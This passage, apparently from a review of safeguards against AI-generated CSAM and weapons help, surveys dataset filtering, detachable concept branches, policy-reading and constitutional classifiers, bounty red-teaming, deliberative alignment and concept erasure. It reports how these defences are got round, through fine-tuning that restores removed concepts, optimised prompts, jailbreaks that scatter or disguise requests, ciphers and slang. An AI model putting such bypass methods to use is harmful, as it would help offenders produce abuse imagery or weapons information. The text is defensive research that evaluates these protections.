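Kale and colleagues tested fusion on photographs of celebrities' faces. They trained each model on 4,000 pictures of people with a particular hair colour and no glasses, plus between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with glasses and some other hair colour, so no picture combined that hair colour with glasses. The models could still generate blonde people wearing glasses, but how often they did so depended on the number of training pictures with glasses. About 0.1% of the generated images showed the combination when there were 750 such pictures, and 1.5% did when there were 1,000.

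This sharp rise suggests that a developer might prevent fusion by removing most pictures of one concept, without finding them all. A further experiment, with black hair, was less encouraging. It used a sampling method meant to bring out what a model can do rather than what it usually does. The combination appeared in 9% of images when the model had trained on only 64 pictures with glasses, and in 27% when it had trained on 250.

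The two experiments differ in hair colour as well as in sampling method, so they don't show how much the method contributed. Kale and colleagues conclude that partial cleaning may work but must meet a high standard. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a safeguard, since an offender will use whichever method works best.

### Concept filtering and the measure Q

Creţu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of filtering as a defence against CSAM. They define a concept as a property together with a function L that returns "true" for images showing something with that property. Concept filtering starts with a training set D of images x and captions t, chooses a list C′ of concepts, and trains the model on

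D \ {(x, t) : L_c(x) is true for some c in C′}

The aim is to make an unwanted concept very hard to generate, even if it is not itself on the list of concepts to remove. Here the unwanted concept is CSAM, and the researchers removed "child", which is narrower and less ambiguous than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition of "child" covers any depiction of a person under 18, including artworks and partial views, because a model might otherwise learn the concept from paintings even after the photographs are removed.

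A perfectly secure model would never produce the unwanted concept, whatever the prompt, but nobody can try every prompt. The researchers therefore measure how difficult the task is, using a game modelled on those in cryptography:

1. The attacker may first alter the model, for example by fine-tuning it.
2. The attacker draws a prompt and some starting noise according to a chosen strategy.
3. The model generates an image.
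4. The attacker wins if the image has all the properties the attacker wants, which may include a style, an apparent age or a likeness to a real person.

If each query succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n queries is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The measure Q is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

If r is 0.23, eleven queries give a 94.4% chance of success and twelve give 95.7%, so Q is 12. In the experiments on hair and glasses, a rate of 0.1% corresponds to a Q of about 3,000, 1.5% to a Q of 199, and 27% to a Q of 10.

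A defence is adequate against a given attack if the time needed to alter the model, plus Q times the time per image, exceeds some long period. Creţu and colleagues give twenty years as an example. If generating and checking an image takes a minute, twenty years allows about 10.5 million queries, so r would have to be below roughly one in 3.5 million.

### What the filter left behind

Creţu and colleagues tested more than twenty child detectors. The most sensitive combines a model that uses both the picture and its caption with a search of the caption for words that refer to children. It had a detection rate of 93.9% and a false alarm rate of 35%. Those rates were 87.9% and 10.9% for the best method using pictures alone, and 58.8% and 5.9% for the best using captions alone.

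The researchers used the combined detector to filter two public datasets. CC3M is a varied collection of web images with cleaned-up captions, and LAION-Face contains web images in which software had found a face.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of images removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Filter's detection rate | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Estimated pictures of children left | 9,800 | 519,000 |

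Another detector reached 92.4% on LAION-Face, but running it on the whole dataset would have cost about $23,400 and taken more than thirty years if it processed one image at a time. Commercial training sets are far larger. If 7% of the images in a collection of two billion show children, a filter that misses 6% of those images leaves more than eight million of them in the collection.

The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset. They used the design of Stable Diffusion 1, an open-weight generator popular with offenders, and kept the starting weights, data order and random noise the same so that any difference would come from the filtering. They trained only the network that forms the image. As is standard practice, they used a pretrained text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, so the filtering did not affect what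 the encoder had already learned about the word "child".

### Prompting, fine-tuning and personalisation

The researchers used images of a child wearing glasses as a proxy for CSAM and tested whether the models could generate them. They recruited 1,135 people online to judge the images. Each person saw twelve images from a single experiment and rated, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each image showed a child wearing glasses. Any rating on the confident side counted as a success.

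| Attack on the filtered model | Q, CC3M | Q, LAION-Face | Mean rated age, CC3M | Mean rated age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from a fixed list | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Prompts improved automatically | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children | One more than unfiltered | Same as unfiltered | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Dataset filtering forces an attacker to make up to about ten extra queries, according to *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), a statement from Creţu's research centre, CISPA.

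The figures for automatic prompting understate the effort that attack required. Each run of the search generated 200 images and selected one, and Q counts only the selected images. The figures for the fixed list reflect the effort better.

Creţu and colleagues attribute the lower Q on LAION-Face to its greater size, and expect filtering to do even less for commercial models trained on billions of images. That seems likely, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The filter also missed twice the share of children in LAION-Face, which consists entirely of pictures with faces.

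Filtering raised the average rated age in the models' images from about seven and a half to about fifteen. Since anyone under 18 counted as a success, many of the filtered models' successes were teenagers. Q would have been higher if only younger children had counted, so the filter probably protects them better than the headline figures suggest. Fine-tuning for well under an hour on a single graphics card reversed much of the increase in age. The remaining gap was about three years after adjusting for image style and quality.

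Personalisation fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of one person so that it can draw that person in new settings. The researchers tested it with public pictures of three child actors who had become famous after the training data was collected. They found no significant difference between the filtered and unfiltered models in how often the images showed a child wearing glasses or in how closely the images resembled the actor. The test could have missed a modest effect because it used only ten images per child from each model and five raters, whom the researchers chose from their colleagues to avoid showing the images to strangers.

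Requiring even ten extra queries may help a provider that hosts its own model and can monitor users. Suppose a separate detector flags each attempt with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. A user who needs two attempts goes undetected 64% of the time, while one who needs twelve does so only 7% of the time. Open-weight models don't gain this protection because nobody monitors their use. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering only by itself and call for research on combining it with detection, though they doubt that small barriers will deter people this motivated.

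### A perfect filter

These results might be due to the detector, since a better one would leave fewer pictures of children in the data. To find out what a perfect filter could achieve, Creţu and colleagues used Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character. It was released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so it was certain to be missing from the model's training data.

Prompting alone never produced the character Sprigatito, although the researchers tried its name and twenty written descriptions several times each. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 generated images showed it wearing glasses. The name contains the Spanish word for "kitten", which might have helped, so they repeated the test with the name's letters scrambled. After more extensive fine-tuning, 85 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses.

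This means that better detection would not solve the problem for open-weight models. The model had kept its knowledge of glasses and of how people and animals wear them, so it needed to learn only the missing character.

The result is more encouraging for models that users can reach only through prompts, since no prompt produced Sprigatito. But a child is probably easier to reconstruct than an unfamiliar cartoon character. A model trained on images of millions of adults has already learned most of what people look like, and a user can describe a young person in ordinary words. The result is therefore weak evidence that a perfect filter would stop a model from drawing children.

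### Side effects on related concepts

Filtering out pictures of children also removes whatever else those pictures show. Creţu and colleagues compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data by generating images from the one-word prompts "woman", "mother" and "playground".

Filtering made the LAION-Face model much worse at generating playgrounds, probably because every picture in that dataset contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds mostly belong to children. The same filter caused no significant loss on CC3M, which has many pictures without people. Filtering also made the women generated for the prompt "mother" look about nine years older on LAION-Face and more than twelve years older on CC3M. On LAION-Face, images of women and mothers also looked more like paintings and less like photographs.

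False alarms caused only some of these effects. A filter with far fewer false alarms corrected the age of mothers and the style of women on LAION-Face. On CC3M, however, it led to fewer recognisable playgrounds and more images of mothers that looked like artworks, neither of which had been a significant problem with the original filter. A standard measure of overall image quality changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons, so a developer who checked only that measure would have missed most of these effects.

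### How well do glasses stand in for the forbidden concept?

Like CSAM, an image of a child wearing glasses combines two concepts that a model can learn separately. Creţu and colleagues also chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. The two cases differ in several important ways, which bias the results in different directions.

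The filtered models may not have needed fusion. The filter missed thousands of pictures of children, some of whom were presumably wearing glasses, so a model could have learned the combination directly from those pictures. After a developer has removed known CSAM, any that remains should be much rarer than pictures of children in glasses. This difference makes filtering look weaker than it would be against CSAM. The experiment on hair and glasses doesn't have this problem, because its training data contained no examples of the combination.

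The test also exaggerates the danger in two other ways. First, glasses are easy to add. They are small, sit in a fixed place, and appear in photographs of people of almost every age and appearance, whereas lawful pornography shows only adults. If variety matters for real photographs as it did for Sethi and colleagues' drawings, adding glasses to an unfamiliar kind of person should be easier for a model than producing the forbidden combination. Second, the test images mostly show faces, and any bodies in them are clothed. A model that can draw a convincing portrait may fail at a more complicated scene.

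The reliance on faces also makes the experiment understate the danger. The filtered models had trouble making people look young, and raters judged age largely from faces. Some abuse images show no face, so a model could produce them without overcoming that difficulty, and the test doesn't measure how well filtering would prevent them. The experiment's small scale probably understates the danger too. A commercial generator learns from far more pictures and draws better, and offenders can spend much longer than a research team looking for a method that works.

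With biases in both directions, a Q of 12 for glasses is not an estimate of Q for CSAM.

A proxy can more easily show that a defence fails than that it works, but both conclusions depend on how closely the proxy resembles CSAM. Inferring failure requires assuming that CSAM is not much harder to generate than the proxy, and inferring success requires assuming that it is not easier. In terms of difficulty, however, glasses are better suited to showing success, because a model that could not generate such an easy combination would probably fail at a harder one.

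One successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails on the proxy, but to show that it works, a tester would have to rule out every prompt, form of fine-tuning and sampling method that an offender might try. Even for a single attack, showing with 95% confidence that the success rate is below one in 3.5 million would take about 10.5 million images without a success. Creţu and colleagues generated 2,400 for their main experiments. They also argue that, for Q itself, a handful of queries is enough to show that a defence is inadequate, but even a large number may not show that it is adequate, because some offenders have plenty of time and computing power.

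The results on fine-tuning probably carry over to CSAM better than the results on prompting, because they depend less on the choice of glasses. A modest amount of fine-tuning can restore a concept that a filter has removed, as it did for children in two datasets and for a fictional character.

### Removing adult content, or all people

A developer could remove adult content from the training data and keep images of children. A company that doesn't want its model to produce pornography anyway would lose less this way, and the filtering wouldn't affect how the model depicts playgrounds and mothers. But "sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define and therefore hard to filter. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed images that an automatic detector had scored as highly likely to be explicit, and Creţu and colleagues cite later studies in which the model still generated sexual content.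 The Sprigatito result also suggests that fine-tuning could restore adult content even after a perfect filter. If a developer removed both concepts, an attacker would have to restore both, but neither Creţu and colleagues nor Kale and colleagues tested how much harder that would be.

The most drastic option is to remove every picture of a person from the training data. OpenAI did this for one version of GLIDE, an early image generator, and could not get it to draw people. This is good evidence that the removal prevents misuse through prompts, although it comes from OpenAI's own attempts. However, such a model is of little use for most of what customers want, and anyone who can alter the weights could try to train it on pictures of people.

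### Keeping restricted concepts in a detachable branch

Filtering throws away everything in a picture because of one thing in it. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, propose training on the restricted pictures but storing what the model learns about the restricted concept in a separate part of the network, which the developer then deletes. (Developers of language models have tried filtering and separation on text as well.)

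The method changes the attention layers, which connect the words of a prompt to parts of the picture. It adds a removable branch with its own weights alongside a shared one. During training, another model splits the caption of each restricted picture into two parts. The part that names the restricted thing goes to the removable branch. The part that describes the rest of the scene, with a neutral placeholder for the restricted thing, goes to the shared branch. For a picture of a rifle lying on sand, the shared branch receives only a description of a dark object on sand.

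In a toy experiment, the researchers trained a model on handwritten digits, treating 5 to 9 as restricted and including thick strokes only among the restricted digits. After they deleted the removable branch, the model could draw 0 to 4 in thick strokes, a combination it had never seen, but did not draw 5 to 9. The method thus deliberately uses concept fusion to carry useful features over from restricted pictures to permitted ones.

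In a larger test, Sundara Rajan and colleagues used CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. They restricted eleven categories, including children, weapons and copyrighted characters, along with harmless ones such as dogs and jeans. About 38% of the pictures contained at least one. They then asked each model for restricted things in 5,500 prompts, and measured how well it followed permitted prompts on two benchmarks:

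| Training | Restricted thing appears when requested | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 56.4% | 84.2 | 5.59 |
| Pristine, with the branch deleted | 13.3% | 82.3 | 5.02 |
| Restricted pictures excluded | 5.9% | 79.3 | 4.79 |

Pristine recovered about 60% of the quality lost to filtering on one benchmark and 30% on the other, but the restricted things appeared more than twice as often as with filtering. If these were success rates for a single concept, Q would be 4 with all pictures, 22 with Pristine and 50 with filtering. All three are far below the millions of queries that a twenty-year barrier requires. The rates are averages over the eleven categories, so the rate for children may be quite different.

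This method would have two further problems if used against CSAM. It needs pictures of whatever it isolates, so a developer could isolate children or adult content but not CSAM itself. The developer would also have to decide which features of the restricted pictures are safe to pass on, because the harm combines two lawful concepts. Captions control this only loosely. One test measured whether a model could draw dogs made of materials such as bronze, which it had seen mainly on restricted objects. When the researchers moved the material from the shared half of the caption to the removable half, the similarity to reference pictures fell only from 0.71 to 0.68.

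Sundara Rajan and colleagues do not report any test in which an attacker fine-tunes the model after the branch is removed. An attacker with the weights would start from a model that already draws restricted things more often than a filtered model does. Creţu and colleagues restored the missing concept by fine-tuning even when the training data had contained no trace of it.

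## Training from a written description of the harm

A developer can write a specification of the harm instead of relying on a proxy, and this doesn't require holding any of the material. Developers use specifications by having a model read the text each time it judges a case, having a model write artificial training examples from it, or training a model to recall it and reason from it before answering.

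### Reading the policy when judging

Most safety classifiers learn a policy indirectly, from thousands of examples that people have labeled according to it. A policy-reading classifier takes the policy itself as input, along with the content to be judged, and gives a verdict with its reasoning. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Developers supply their own policy and can revise it without retraining the model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the approach does especially well on new or changing harms, and where developers have too few examples to train a classifier.

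The developer needs no harmful examples, but OpenAI needed labelled examples of some harms to teach the model to apply a written policy. It trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind this approach, by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. A model trained on many policies may be able to apply a policy for which it was given no labelled examples.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for a test in which each model judged a text under several policies at once and scored only if every verdict was right:

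| Model | Texts with every verdict right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before training on policies | 32.5% |

The strict scoring makes these figures look low. If each text came with five policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% accuracy overall would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. Training on policies raised the larger open model's score by 14 percentage points. But OpenAI does not say whether any of the policies covered a harm that was absent from training, so the test provides little evidence about how well the models handle a harm with no training examples.

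OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model that reads the policy. Reading the policy is also slow and takes a lot of computing. In some launches, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing. To reduce this, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that pick out content in a domain such as biology, and Safety Reasoner reads only that content. Developers could train such a filter on ordinary biology, because it only has to recognise the subject, not the harm. However, if the filter misses a harmful request, the request never reaches the model that reads the policy.

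Both released models handle only text. OpenAI also uses Safety Reasoner to check images and video from its own generators, but gives no detection rates for that use.

### Writing training examples from the policy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a specification to produce training data at Anthropic. They call the specification a constitution, and the method works as follows:

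1. Write lists of restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list covers acquiring, making and dispersing certain agents. The permitted list includes school chemistry, cooking and common medicines.
2. Take a "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, and have it write requests in every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers.
3. Use another model to remove any refusals that slipped in.
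4. Multiply the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
5. Train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers, and include ordinary harmless text in both.
6. Choose thresholds that catch as many test jailbreaks as possible within a fixed limit on false alarms.

The classifier for answers updates its score after every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through. In a test of 10,000 jailbreak outputs, harmful information appeared before the cut-off in about 1.2% of cases.

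Adding examples written from the permitted list improved the detection of jailbreaks by more than 40%, even though the classifiers already had other harmless text. A classifier that confuses chemistry homework with weapons work needs a high threshold to keep false alarms down, but that threshold also lets more attacks through.

Training on synthetic examples also worked better than giving a model written instructions. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was only instructed on what to flag. The small trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run. The larger model still did worse when 32 worked examples were added to its instructions. Those instructions described the harm only briefly, though, so a model given the full constitution might have done better.

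The trained classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. They affected chemistry more, blocking an extra 3.4% of users' harmless chemistry questions and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a collection of very difficult science problems.

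The jailbreaks in this test used techniques missing from the training data, but they were all attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, a harm that the constitution described. The test therefore shows that the classifiers could recognise a harm described in the constitution when the jailbreak technique was new, but not how they would respond to a harm that the constitution left out.

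### Paying people to break the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues also had people try to jailbreak an earlier prototype. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a domain. Participants had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model scored each answer against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and counted it as a success if it earned at least half as many points as the unguarded model's answer.

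Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. No single report matched the full detail of an unguarded model on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining reports. Many of the higher scores came from exploiting the checklist, for example with very long answers, rather than from beating the classifiers.

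This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so nobody could have deployed it. A later version refused 1.74%. It also stopped more of the recorded attacks in a sample than the prototype had, but participants had not designed those attacks to beat the later version. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers produced one universal jailbreak.

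The focus on universal jailbreaks suits weapons, because a novice needs help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process that succeeds only if every step does. They assume that each step has a 95% chance of success with detailed help and 50% with partial help, and that an attacker facing the classifiers gets detailed help 60% of the time and partial help otherwise. The chance of completing a step is then

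0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over fifty steps, the chance of completing the process falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 0.0002% (0.77⁵⁰). In this model, the steps are independent and there are no retries, so the reduction would be smaller in practice.

Such multiplication does not protect against CSAM, because a single image is a complete harm. An offender who succeeds once in ten attempts has still produced one. A defence could therefore pass Anthropic's test for universal jailbreaks and still be inadequate for CSAM.

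### The cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long text so that no part of it looked harmful, or get the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer would miss the meaning. Such tricks also made the model less capable. Its score on the hardest GPQA questions fell from 74% to 32% with one trick and to 49% with another.

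The researchers replaced the classifier for requests with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the request. This increased the computation required by half, so they added a first classifier that needs less computation, screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, this first classifier is a linear probe on activations that the protected model already computes.

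An answer that turns harmful halfway through has a harmless first half, yet its label calls the whole answer harmful. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for judging the opening correctly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position t in the text by

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

where z_t is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. If the probe scores the harmless opening at −4 and the harmful part at 3, a position in the harmful part counts about 1,100 times as much, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost.

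People then attacked each version. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets at least half the detail of an unguarded model on more than five of eight questions:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per thousand | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
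| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two-stage system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in compute is large and well supported. The gain in security is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. The questions, the bounties and the protected models also changed between tests. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours, but experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find some for the two-stage system without the probe.

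### Training a model to reason from the policy

A specification can also shape the main model. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Sort a set of prompts by safety category, and put the relevant part of the specification in front of each one. The model writes reasoning that refers to the specification, then an answer.
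3. Have a second model, which can also read the specification, discard the poor responses.
4. Delete the specification from the examples and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the second model's judgements as the reward.

Earlier methods used a specification only to label examples, so the trained model never saw the specification itself. OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless prompts, and that the training generalised strongly to unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's announcement does not describe a test in which a whole category of harm was left out of training.

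Deliberative alignment needs harmful prompts but no harmful answers, because the right response to such a prompt is usually a refusal. It is therefore less demanding than a classifier for answers, which must learn from examples of the forbidden content.

Later work suggests the old behaviour can survive this training. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had seven reasoning models write policy-based responses and trained six smaller models on those responses. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers, often to prompts they answered safely on most other tries. When an answer was unsafe, the model's internal activations tended to be closer to those of the same model before safety training.

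The researchers used this pattern to choose the safest of eight answers, picking the one whose activations had moved furthest from the original model's. On three collections of jailbreaks, this reduced the success rate by an average of 28% to 35%. It also reduced scores by about 8% on mathematics problems and 11% on general knowledge. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe answers come from the original model. Their evidence is a correlation. It comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters that learned from other models' reasoning, so it may not apply to OpenAI's models. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model that can recite a policy has lost the habits the policy forbids.

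### The nuclear classifier

The classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA shows how people who hold secrets can use a written specification to pass on knowledge to people who aren't allowed to see those secrets. The agency did its red-teaming in what Axios described as a top secret environment. Its staff then wrote a list of indicators at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic without sharing the underlying secrets. The list distinguishes worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

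Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, but it does not say whether the classifier takes the list as input or was trained on examples based on it. After each round of tests on synthetic prompts, the agency checked the verdicts and Anthropic improved the classifier. Because the prompts were synthetic, the agency never had to read users' conversations.

The 94.8% detection rate (roughly eleven misses in 220 harmful prompts) and the absence of false alarms probably overstate the classifier's accuracy. The synthetic prompts were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and Anthropic does not say whether it took the final measurements on prompts it had not used to make the improvements.

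Live traffic was harder to classify. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about nuclear weapons in the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know that it was running. Anthropic gives no detection or false alarm rate for live traffic.

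The agency cannot list a detail that is too secret to share. A question about that detail in ordinary technical language might match no indicator, and neither Anthropic's staff nor its model would recognise its importance. Someone building a weapon would probably also ask more obvious questions, which would give the classifier other chances to detect them. The agency can also test the classifier on questions about secret details in its own secure environment, without telling Anthropic what it asked.

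### Synthetic examples are still examples

Developers can train from a written specification instead of collecting harmful examples, but a model often has to generate those examples. Sharma and colleagues' method, for instance, generates harmful requests and answers in bulk. This is lawful for chemical weapons, but the answers may be hazardous, the same problem researchers face when they gather dangerous biology into one dataset. For CSAM images, it is illegal under US law, because generating the training examples would itself be the crime.

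The three uses of a specification therefore face different obstacles:

| Use of the specification | Harmful material it requires | Weapons, in text | Requests for CSAM, in text | CSAM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model reads it when judging | None for the new harm, except to test the result | Open | Open | Open to build; only an authorised partner can measure the detection rate |
| A model writes training examples from it | Synthetic requests, and synthetic answers for a classifier that checks answers | Lawful, but the answers may be dangerous | Legally uncertain | Closed to developers |
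| Developers train a model to reason from it | Harmful prompts | Open | Legally uncertain | Closed to developers if the prompts include the images |

The US definition of CSAM covers visual depictions, so it does not include a written request for an image. But Kale and colleagues say that it is illegal in the United States to prompt a model directly for such images. A cautious company may avoid adding such requests to a text classifier's training set as well as sending them to an image generator, though the two acts are different. Kale and colleagues leave text to future work. They do say that writing prompts for sexual extortion, or code for software that "undresses" people in photographs, is more ethically ambiguous than writing malware, and that it raises concerns about the law and researchers' wellbeing similar to those raised by red-teaming for CSAM.

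Defenders of the method can reply that a developer who could lawfully write synthetic requests, but not synthetic answers, might still keep much of the benefit. In a sample of attacks from Anthropic's bounty programme, 14% succeeded against the model's own refusals. Adding the classifier for requests reduced this to 2%, and adding the one for answers reduced it to 0.5%. The same approach could screen prompts typed into an image generator, but it would do nothing about an uploaded picture, a harmless-looking prompt that produces an abusive image, or an open-weight model whose user has removed the classifier.

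The nuclear project also suggests a division of labour for CSAM. A hotline or police force could study real requests, give developers a list of indicators and check a classifier's verdicts, so the developer would never handle the material. This would work best for text, because a written list of indicators is a poor substitute for example images.

### Words the authors do not know

Offenders may use slang or coded phrases that the people writing a specification don't know. A language model that writes synthetic requests will draw on words it already associates with the harm, so if the slang is missing from both the specification and the model's training, generating more examples will still leave it out.

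A capable model can decode a cipher by reasoning, because a cipher follows a rule. In an example from OpenAI, o1 decoded an enciphered request, recognised that it broke the policy and refused. The meaning of slang used as code is arbitrary, so a model can work it out by reasoning only if the context reveals it.

To counter ciphers, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained their request classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication with the model, whatever the hidden content. This requires no knowledge of the harm, but it also blocks people who enjoy puzzles or invented languages. It doesn't cover a term whose meaning the user and the model already share.

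A stronger reply is that, to get help, an attacker must use language the protected model understands, so a classifier of similar ability that sees the whole exchange should understand it too. This argument is stronger for probes, because they use the protected model's own activations. But even if the model represents what a phrase means, the probe may not have learned to treat that meaning as harmful. Classifiers are also usually smaller than the models they protect, so an attacker may be able to use language that only the larger model understands. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, used a classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5 to guard Claude Opus 4.

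This reply fails altogether when people write to each other, because no model has to understand their messages. A platform looking for offenders who trade material in private slang must learn the slang from somewhere. Kale and colleagues urge AI companies to join programmes that share adversarial prompts across platforms, which would help keep a specification up to date. But those prompts are real examples of the harm in text form, so filling the specification's gaps this way means collecting some of the material it was meant to replace.

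### Boundaries that the text leaves open

A policy that forbids "dangerous chemistry" does little to help a model decide whether to answer a question about storing pesticides. The permitted list in Anthropic's constitution helps by describing harmless subjects related to the harm. Sharma and colleagues found they could reduce false alarms by checking what a classifier had wrongly blocked, adding those subjects to the permitted list and training again. Developers can do this lawfully for any harm, since the additions are all benign.

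Correcting a restricted list that is too narrow is harder, because developers need cases that the list missed to discover the problem. They can hire red-teamers to produce such cases for chemical weapons, but for CSAM they depend on reports from users, hotlines and the police, which arrive after the harm has occurred.

Classifiers that read a written policy have an advantage here because a developer can correct the text and apply it immediately. OpenAI, for example, starts with a strict policy when it launches a model and adjusts it as the company learns about the risks. But more precise wording doesn't help when the classifier lacks a fact it needs. Even if the policy sets the limit at exactly 18, a model looking at a picture of an unknown 17-year-old still has to guess their age.

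### What the model already knows

Every use of a specification relies on a model to connect its words with cases. To apply the phrase "synthesis of a restricted agent", a model must be able to recognise such a synthesis, which it must have learned from its earlier training data. Developers have in effect moved the examples from the classifier's training set to the language model's pretraining data, where nobody labelled or counted them.

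Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence of this dependence. At the same detection rate, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry questions, which suggests that smaller ones lacked the knowledge to tell difficult science from dangerous science. Classifiers also worked best when the researchers built them from a model with no earlier safety training, probably because a model that has learned one definition of harm has to unlearn parts of it to follow a new one.

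Pretraining text covers child abuse better than it covers classified weapon designs. With images, however, the more thoroughly developers clean the training data, the less direct experience the model has of what they want it to recognise. A vision model could in principle read a definition of CSAM and apply it to a picture, but a responsible developer will have removed all known CSAM from the training data. The model would have to combine what it learned about children with what it learned about adult sexual content, and so might fail on the same images as a pair of proxy detectors.

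## Erasing a concept by its name

In concept erasure, a developer names a concept, such as "nudity", and edits a trained image generator's weights so that it stops drawing that concept. The developer doesn't need to collect any images, and users of an open-weight model can't simply switch the erasure off, as they can a separate filter.

### Reversing the guidance

A diffusion model often takes 50 steps to make a picture. At each step t, it predicts the noise in the current image x_t. It can do this with a prompt c, giving ε(x_t, c, t), or without one, giving ε(x_t, t). The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. Generators usually exaggerate it, a technique called classifier-free guidance:

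guided prediction = ε(x_t, t) + α[ε(x_t, c, t) − ε(x_t, t)], with α above 1

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, reverse this pull. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from the probabilities that the edited model should give to images. If P*(x) is the original model's probability for image x, and P*(c|x) is the probability that x shows the concept c, they want

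P(x) ∝ P*(x) / P*(c|x)^η

An image becomes less probable the more clearly it shows the concept, and η sets the strength of the effect. By Bayes' rule, P*(c|x) is proportional to P*(x|c) / P*(x). Substituting this and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

∇log P(x) = ∇log P*(x) − η[∇log P*(x|c) − ∇log P*(x)]

In a diffusion model, each of these gradients corresponds to a noise prediction. The edited model's target when it receives the prompt c is therefore

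ε*(x_t, t) − η[ε*(x_t, c, t) − ε*(x_t, t)]

This is the guidance formula with α replaced by −η. Suppose that at one point in the image the original model predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. If η is 1, the target is −0.1. If a user then applies ordinary guidance with α at 7.5, the edited model predicts −2.05, compared with 2.45 before the edit.

Over 1,000 training updates, one copy of the model learns to match a target that a frozen copy computes. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network, and is suited to erasing an artist's name. The other, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers, so it can suppress a concept that the prompt doesn't mention. On 4,703 test prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and ESD-u reduced this to 134.

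### Rewriting what a phrase contributes

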